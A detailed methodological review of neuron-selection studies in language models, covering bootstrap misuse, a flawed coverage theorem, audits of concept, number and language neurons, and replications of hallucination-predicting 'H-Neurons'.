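If no unit is selective, two bootstrap resamples still correlate at 0.5, and their top-1% sets share about 13% of their members instead of 1%. The bootstrap measures how much a result varies around the value from one stimulus set, so agreement between resamples is not a replication rate.

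Counting only how often each label wins across repeated random halves has the same problem as counting wins across bootstrap resamples, because a random half's average varies around the full set's average as much as a resample's does. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes half-size subsamples as the kind that most closely mimics the bootstrap. The useful comparison is between the two disjoint halves of the same split.

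The bootstrap is especially misleading when the candidates are close. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, showed that the ordinary bootstrap generally fails to recover the distribution of a rank when items are nearly tied, even in very large samples. Suppose two concepts fit a neuron equally well, so that each would win on half of new stimulus sets. In the observed set, one is slightly ahead by chance, and resamples of that set tend to favor it. The first concept's share of wins across resamples is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so in one stimulus set out of ten, one of the two concepts wins at least 95% of the resamples. Hall and Miller found that much smaller resamples can fix this, although choosing their size is difficult. The ordinary bootstrap works well when one item is clearly in the lead.

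### Does the coverage guarantee hold?

Yan and colleagues also state a theorem about the prediction set. It assumes that the best concept, c*, is on the list and beats every other concept by a margin of at least Δ. Let p be the error probability at which r(p/|C|) = Δ/2, and let k(S) be the number of resamples won by labels in S. The theorem is

P(c* ∈ S) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K − i), summed from i = 0 to K − k(S) − 1

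where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i resamples out of K. The first step of the proof is sound: if c* is not in S, it can have won at most K − k(S) resamples. The proof then treats the resamples as K independent trials, each of which c* wins with a probability of at least 1 − p.

Even for independent trials, the sum has the wrong upper limit. It should be k(S) − 1, because c* can be missing from S only if at least k(S) trials went wrong. With 100 resamples and k(S) = 95, the published sum stops at 4 errors instead of 94. At p = 0.05, the published sum gives a guarantee of only 44%, and the guarantee falls to zero if S contains every label that won a resample. The mistake comes from a lemma in the appendix that sums the wrong tail of the binomial distribution. Taken literally, the lemma would make c* certain to win every resample. The appendix also swaps p and 1 − p relative to the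 main text.

Even with the sum corrected, the guarantee has a more serious problem, because p describes new stimulus sets from the population, whereas all the resamples come from one set. If that set happens to favour the wrong concept, most of the resamples will too. Yet with t at 95% of K, the corrected guarantee approaches certainty as K grows, for any p below 0.95, so a researcher could become certain of a label from twenty images just by running more resamples.

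Suppose there are two candidates, their score difference is normally distributed, and the wrong one would win on 40% of new stimulus sets (p = 0.4). The chance that 100 resamples exclude c* is then about 10⁻³¹ under the corrected formula, but the actual chance is about 3.5%, and it is still 2.9% with unlimited resamples. The binomial step is therefore invalid, although wrongly excluding c* 3.5% of the time would be acceptable in practice. The rate could be different with a thousand candidates, and simulations with known answers would be the best way to measure it.

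The margin Δ can also be too small to give a useful guarantee. Two rare concepts differ in accuracy by at most 0.002, and with 10,000 stimuli and 1,000 concepts, a margin of 0.002 gives p ≈ 1,960, which is meaningless as a probability. When p is small, the label from the full stimulus set is already correct with probability at least 1 − p, so the bootstrap adds little to the guarantee.

The binomial argument works if the researcher divides the stimuli into K separate, independent parts and labels the neuron on each. However, p is larger because each part has only n/K stimuli. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) sets similar conditions for using pairs of disjoint halves to limit false positives in a different selection problem. Its theorem requires independent observations, and the selection on each half, including any tuning based on the data, may use only that half.

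### Confounds that every resample keeps

All these bounds assume independently drawn stimuli. The earlier set of 1,000 sentences from 20 templates was equivalent to about 64 independent sentences. Using 64 instead of 1,000 in the formula for accuracy, with 1,000 candidate concepts, raises r from 0.07 to 0.29. Resampling single sentences would miss this increase, because nearly every resample would contain all 20 templates.

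Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to respond to cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to one hospital's markings. Suppose all the X-rays with cloudy lungs came from that hospital, and the candidate list includes "lung opacity" but not the markings. "Lung opacity" could then be the best match in all 100 resamples, and more X-rays from the same sources would only make the wrong label look more certain. Resampling whole hospitals could reveal the problem if several hospitals had supplied X-rays of cloudy lungs and only some used the markings. If they all came from one hospital, only X-rays of other kinds could reveal it, as with the tanks under blue skies.

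## Audits of concept, number and hallucination neurons, 2026

In 2026, several studies re-tested types of neurons that earlier papers had reported. Wu and colleagues looked for concept, number and language neurons in 17 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters from five developers. Other studies re-examined "hallucination neurons", whose activity reportedly predicts when a language model's answer is false.

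### Concept neurons

Wu and colleagues searched for MLP neurons that respond to a single concept, and found that d′ fell from about 6 to about 2 on held-out data. On the same data, several concepts scored below the null, the level that arbitrary pseudo-concepts reach. These results come from one representative model, so they do not show how the drop varies with model size or developer.

The held-out d′ of 2 is more informative than the d′ of 6, which means very little if the search used few sentences. With five sentences per class, the best of 100,000 neurons with no preference would also have a d′ of about 6. The steering directions in the same study came from three to eight sentences per concept.

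The most selective neurons did not control the concept either. Fixing one of them at a high value made the model's text worse without introducing the concept, but adding a direction across a whole layer did introduce it.

### Number neurons and the selection rule

Wu and colleagues tested number neurons with 40 prompts, from "The number is 1" to "The number is 40". They used part of the prompts to choose the neuron whose activation correlated best with the number, then tested it on the rest. In all 17 models, the held-out correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98.

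This shows that the tuning extends to numbers not used in the selection, but it does not show that the neuron responds to magnitude. A neuron that only distinguished one-digit from two-digit numbers would have a correlation of 0.72 over this range, and one that followed the tens digit would have a correlation of 0.97. All the prompts also use the same template, so the test does not cover other sentences.

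Wu and colleagues selected neurons in two ways, and the choice affected whether the neurons looked like the number neurons in animals, which have a preferred number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation, none of the top neurons in any model had a bell-shaped tuning curve. They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted held-out activations and kept the top 30. They called a neuron bell-shaped if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more variance than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36.

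| Models | Bell-shaped neurons among the top 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Llama (4 models) | 17–43% |
| Mistral (2) | 17% and 40% |
| Phi (2) | 13% and 27% |
| Gemma (2) | 0% and 23% |
| Qwen (7) | 0–10% |

Even the models with no such neurons in the top 30 had hundreds or more among all their well-tuned neurons. A researcher using only the linear rule would have concluded that language models have no neurons of this kind.

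The quadratic rule favours broad curves, although Wu and colleagues call it "shape-agnostic". The table below gives the scores of four hypothetical noise-free neurons.

| Response to the numbers 1 to 40 | Linear correlation | Variance explained by a quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1.00 | 100% |
| Parabola with its peak at 20 | −0.10 | 100% |
| Parabola with its peak at 30 | 0.88 | 100% |
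| Narrow bell around 20 (standard deviation 2) | −0.02 | 25% |

The narrow bell has the clearest preferred number of the four curves, yet both rules would rank it low. One method that doesn't assume a shape is to measure each neuron's response to all 40 numbers in two separate sets of sentences and correlate the two resulting curves. Any reproducible curve would score highly, but this method requires more than one sentence per number.

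The disagreement here came from applying different selection rules to the same prompts, whereas the dispute over vision networks came from applying the same criterion to different numbers of images. Neither disagreement means that the neurons' responses were unreliable.

### Digits and words

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to numbers or to particular digits. They selected the neurons using digits ("17"), then correlated each neuron's tuning curve for digits with its curve for spelled-out numbers ("seventeen"). This in effect splits the data by format.

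The average correlation for number neurons was 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. Random neurons in the same models averaged 0.30 to 0.51. Much of the agreement is therefore not specific to number neurons. A trained model probably represents "17" and "seventeen" similarly, and almost any neuron would show some of that similarity. The advantage over random neurons was large in Phi but modest in Ministral, one of the Mistral models. In the Qwen models, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.64.

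Between 73% and 83% of the bell-shaped neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had a split-half correlation above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because random neurons in some of the models average about 0.5. The paper illustrates the test with a neuron from Llama-3.1-8B whose two curves correlate at 0.96, well above that model's average of 0.65.

The test is evidence that the neurons are not responding to the number of digits, since "seventeen" contains no digits. It is weaker evidence that they are not responding to the tens, because the words from "twenty-one" to "twenty-nine" all contain "twenty", just as the numerals from 21 to 29 all begin with 2.

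### Language neurons

Wu and colleagues looked for language neurons using 44 English sentences and their Chinese translations. They ranked neurons on 32 of the pairs by activation times gradient, an estimate of each neuron's effect on how well the model predicts the text. They then set the top neurons for one language to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the other 12 sentences in each language.

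Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. The sum of the two differences was significantly positive in every model. This indicates some language-specific structure, although a large difference for the Chinese neurons can make the sum positive on its own.

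Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons in nine models by how much their activations differed between Chinese and English. With this ranking, the effect was significant in seven of the nine models for each language. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but the equal counts suggest that it disappeared. Either way, the finding that only Chinese has reliable neurons depends on how the neurons are ranked.

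The confidence intervals come from resampling the 12 test sentences, so they describe uncertainty about the neurons already chosen. They do not show whether another 32 sentence pairs would have led to the same neurons.

Only one of the audit's four findings held in every model without such qualifications, and it did not involve selecting units. Regressions on a whole layer predicted the latitude and longitude of cities in all 17 models, explaining 43% to 68% of the variance. However, the audit compared these regressions with shuffled labels. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, trained token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, so the audit's result does not show how much the later layers contribute.

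### The claim about hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether its answer to a factual question is false. They selected these neurons in four steps:

1. They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong.
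2. They used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer itself.
3. They calculated each neuron's contribution at those tokens, which is the size of the neuron's own output divided by the size of the whole MLP layer's output. They did the same for the remaining tokens, which served as extra negative examples.
4. They trained a logistic regression to recognise the answer tokens of false answers, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

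The regression had an L1 penalty, which adds λ × Σ|θⱼ| to the training loss, where θⱼ is the weight of neuron j. A large enough λ makes most of the weights exactly zero. Gao and colleagues chose λ to balance the classifier's accuracy against the model's performance when the selected neurons were suppressed. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of 348,160 neurons remained.

They then tested the classifiers on new answers, including answers to questions from three other sources: NQ-Open (general questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist (questions about made-up things). The table gives the range over six models.

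| Test questions | Accuracy with H-Neurons | Accuracy with as many random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| NQ-Open | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| BioASQ | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| NonExist | 43–97% | 51–81% |

This is strong evidence that H-Neurons predict false answers, since three of the sources played no part in selecting them. The one failure was Llama-3.1-8B on NonExist, where H-Neurons scored 43% and random neurons 51%. The classifiers also predicted false answers above chance in the corresponding base models, the versions before instruction tuning. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons originate in pre-training. The base models are already pre-trained, so the comparison cannot show what an untrained network would do.

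Outperforming random neurons is weak evidence for a claim about particular neurons, because many other sets of 35 might have predicted false answers equally well, and any of them would also have outperformed a random set.

### The September 2026 re-examination

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Prediction worked in all six combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97.

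They also state that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison is not valid. It sets AUROC minus 0.5 against the original difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. It also attributes the original figures to a different model family, although they match those that Gao and colleagues gave for Gemma 3 4B. Balanced accuracy for a classifier trained on TriviaQA is a better comparison:

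| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 77% | 71% |
| BioASQ | 71% | 78% |
| NQ-Open | 71% | 65% |

Prediction therefore replicated at a broadly similar level. To find out whether the selected neurons were also unique and stable, Cavus and colleagues proposed five diagnostics, three of which apply within a dataset:

- whether each selected neuron has an unselected partner whose activations correlate with its own at more than 0.7 in absolute value
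- how similar the selected sets are between bootstrap resamples, measured as IoU
- how many selected neurons also have the largest weights under an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights instead of absolute ones.

| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| With a correlated partner | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average IoU between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
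| Also selected with the L2 penalty | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 22 chosen neurons had a correlated partner, so close substitutes exist for most of them. Judging whether this is unusual requires a base rate, because most neurons in the network may have such a partner.

The IoUs mean that two resamples shared roughly 60% to 80% of their neurons, far above the near-zero overlap expected by chance when picking ten neurons out of 348,160. Two separate halves would probably agree less than bootstrap resamples do.

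### Two correlated neurons

A small example shows why a selected set can be unstable while prediction stays good. Suppose the activations of two neurons correlate at 0.95, and each correlates at 0.6 with whether an answer is false. For simplicity, we use linear regression with all variables scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With an L1 penalty, the regression minimises

½ × mean of (y − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂|)

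Suppose λ is 0.5 and, in a sample of 200 answers, neuron 1 happens to correlate with the label at 0.61 and neuron 2 at 0.59. With only neuron 1 in the model, its weight is 0.61 − 0.5 = 0.11. Neuron 2's remaining correlation with the label is then 0.59 − 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.49. This is below λ, the threshold for a non-zero weight, so neuron 2 gets a weight of exactly zero. If the two correlations are swapped in the next sample, the regression selects neuron 2 and drops neuron 1.

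Sampling error can easily produce a difference of 0.02 between the correlations, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.018. In samples of this size, the regression would keep only one of the neurons about 77% of the time. About 30% of the time, the regressions on two independent samples would have no selected neuron in common. Prediction would still hardly change, because the correlation with the label is 0.60 for either neuron alone and 0.61 for their average.

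With an L2 penalty of (λ/2)(b₁² + b₂²), the same sample gives weights of 0.26 and 0.23, so both neurons stay in the model. With 50 near-duplicates, the L2 penalty would divide the weight among them, and each could rank below an isolated neuron that predicts less well. The low overlap between the L1 and L2 lists therefore shows that the result depends on the selection rule. It could occur even if each list were perfectly stable across samples.

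With more data in this example, such as 20,000 answers, random differences between the two neurons would be so small that the L1 regression would nearly always keep both. Scoring each neuron separately, as the syntax study did, also avoids the problem because one neuron's score does not depend on the other's.

One of Gao and colleagues' aims was to find a set of neurons comprehensive enough to capture the full signal behind hallucinations. An L1 penalty is poorly suited to this because it tends to leave out near-duplicates of neurons it has already selected. If correlated substitutes are the main cause of the instability, a more lenient overlap measure should reveal it. Researchers could count a match when the second set contains either the same neuron or one that correlates with it above a fixed level.

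### Predicting and localising

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected on different datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open selections shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA selection and MedGemma's BioASQ selection shared three neurons. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in both this overlap and the four-neuron one.

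The probability of four shared neurons would be about 10⁻¹⁷ if both sets were drawn at random from the whole network. That null hypothesis is too easy to reject, because some neurons might be more likely to be selected regardless of the labels. Selecting neurons with shuffled labels on both datasets would give a fairer baseline.

The classifiers transferred better than the sets of neurons did. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma.

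| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The classifier trained on NQ-Open reached 0.81 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. Cavus and colleagues therefore distinguish detection (a set of neurons predicts false answers) from localisation (those particular neurons encode the behaviour). Their results support detection but not localisation. The transfer scores are somewhat uncertain, since the score on NQ-Open itself was 0.63 in one run and 0.70 in another.

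The paper's remaining diagnostic, an intervention, gave weak evidence. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. The paper treats this as confirmation of a causal role, but suppressing neurons that promote false answers should raise accuracy. The judge counted refusals as errors, which could explain part of the drop. The results table also lists 0.482 for random neurons. If that is an accuracy, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons.

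### The strength of the penalty

*Week 2*, a non-peer-reviewed progress report on a personal project page, describes another replication on Gemma 3 4B. The replication varies C, the inverse of the penalty strength λ. With C = 1, the classifier selected 38 neurons, close to the original number. With C = 3, it selected 219 and was four percentage points more accurate.

The neuron with the largest weight at C = 1 ranked fifth at C = 3 and eleventh at C = 10, and the classifier did not select it at C = 0.3 or below. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the best single neuron. The report attributes its large weight to correlated neurons, but the neuron's highest listed correlation with another is only 0.49, so a near-duplicate does not explain the weight.

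Even with the same C, the number of selected neurons varies between replications. Cavus and colleagues also used C = 1 on the same model with TriviaQA, but selected only 9 or 10 neurons. They labelled whole responses as true or false, which left fewer training examples. The size of an L1-selected set therefore depends partly on the analysis, and "fewer than 0.1% of neurons" does not measure how many neurons carry the signal.

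The replication also found that 36 of the 38 neurons reflected response length more than truthfulness when averaged over the whole response. The original method reads only the answer tokens, so length may confound it less. But if false answers tend to be longer in every dataset, neurons that respond to length would pass any split-half test that divides the data by source.

### Beyond factual questions

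Gao and colleagues tested transfer between sets of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in five models on a more varied set of six domains, with 1,000 questions per domain. The domains were general knowledge, science, legal holdings, sentiment in financial news, the morality of actions and vulnerabilities in code.

The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7, but some scores were far below chance. In Nemotron-4B, for example, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements.

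Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that hallucination neurons differ between domains. For tasks with fixed answers, a simpler explanation is that the classifier may be detecting the model's answer rather than hallucination. If most of a model's errors on code come from answering "yes" too often, a classifier can predict them by detecting "yes". The same classifier would score below chance on a task where most errors come from answering "no". Testing only examples on which the model gave the same answer would rule out this explanation.

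They also retrained each classifier with five random seeds. The selected sets had an average IoU of 0.467, which means that two runs shared about 64% of their neurons. This is almost the same as the bootstrap result on TriviaQA. They call it moderate agreement and take it as evidence of a genuine signal. Multiplying the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 changed the rate of false answers by less than one percentage point.

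### Random neurons and pooled datasets

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared selected neurons with random ones in four models, three of them medical, on four sets of medical questions. Selected neurons predicted false answers better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50 neurons. With 500 random neurons from a single layer, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86, within 0.01 of the best result for each model.

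The top 50 neurons also differed between token positions, with IoUs of only 0.004 to 0.032. The L1 penalty cannot explain this, because Vankadaru and colleagues ranked each neuron separately. They conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons and that no small set is special.

However, much of the signal may be the identity of the dataset. The main scores appear to pool all four sets of questions, whose error rates differ enormously. For PMC-LLaMA, 75% of the answers to one set were false, and 7% of the answers to another. A classifier that only recognised the source of a question could use these rates to predict errors. From the counts in the paper, its AUROC would be:

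| Model | Recognising only the dataset | Published classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Exam questions and questions about research abstracts look so different that a classifier could easily tell them apart using a few hundred random neurons. This could explain almost the entire result for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, where classifiers trained and tested on just one of the two sets of exam questions had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.61. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.79 and 0.86 on the same two sets, so it seems to contain information about errors beyond the source of the question. Repeating the comparison of selected and random neurons within each dataset would show whether that information is equally widespread.
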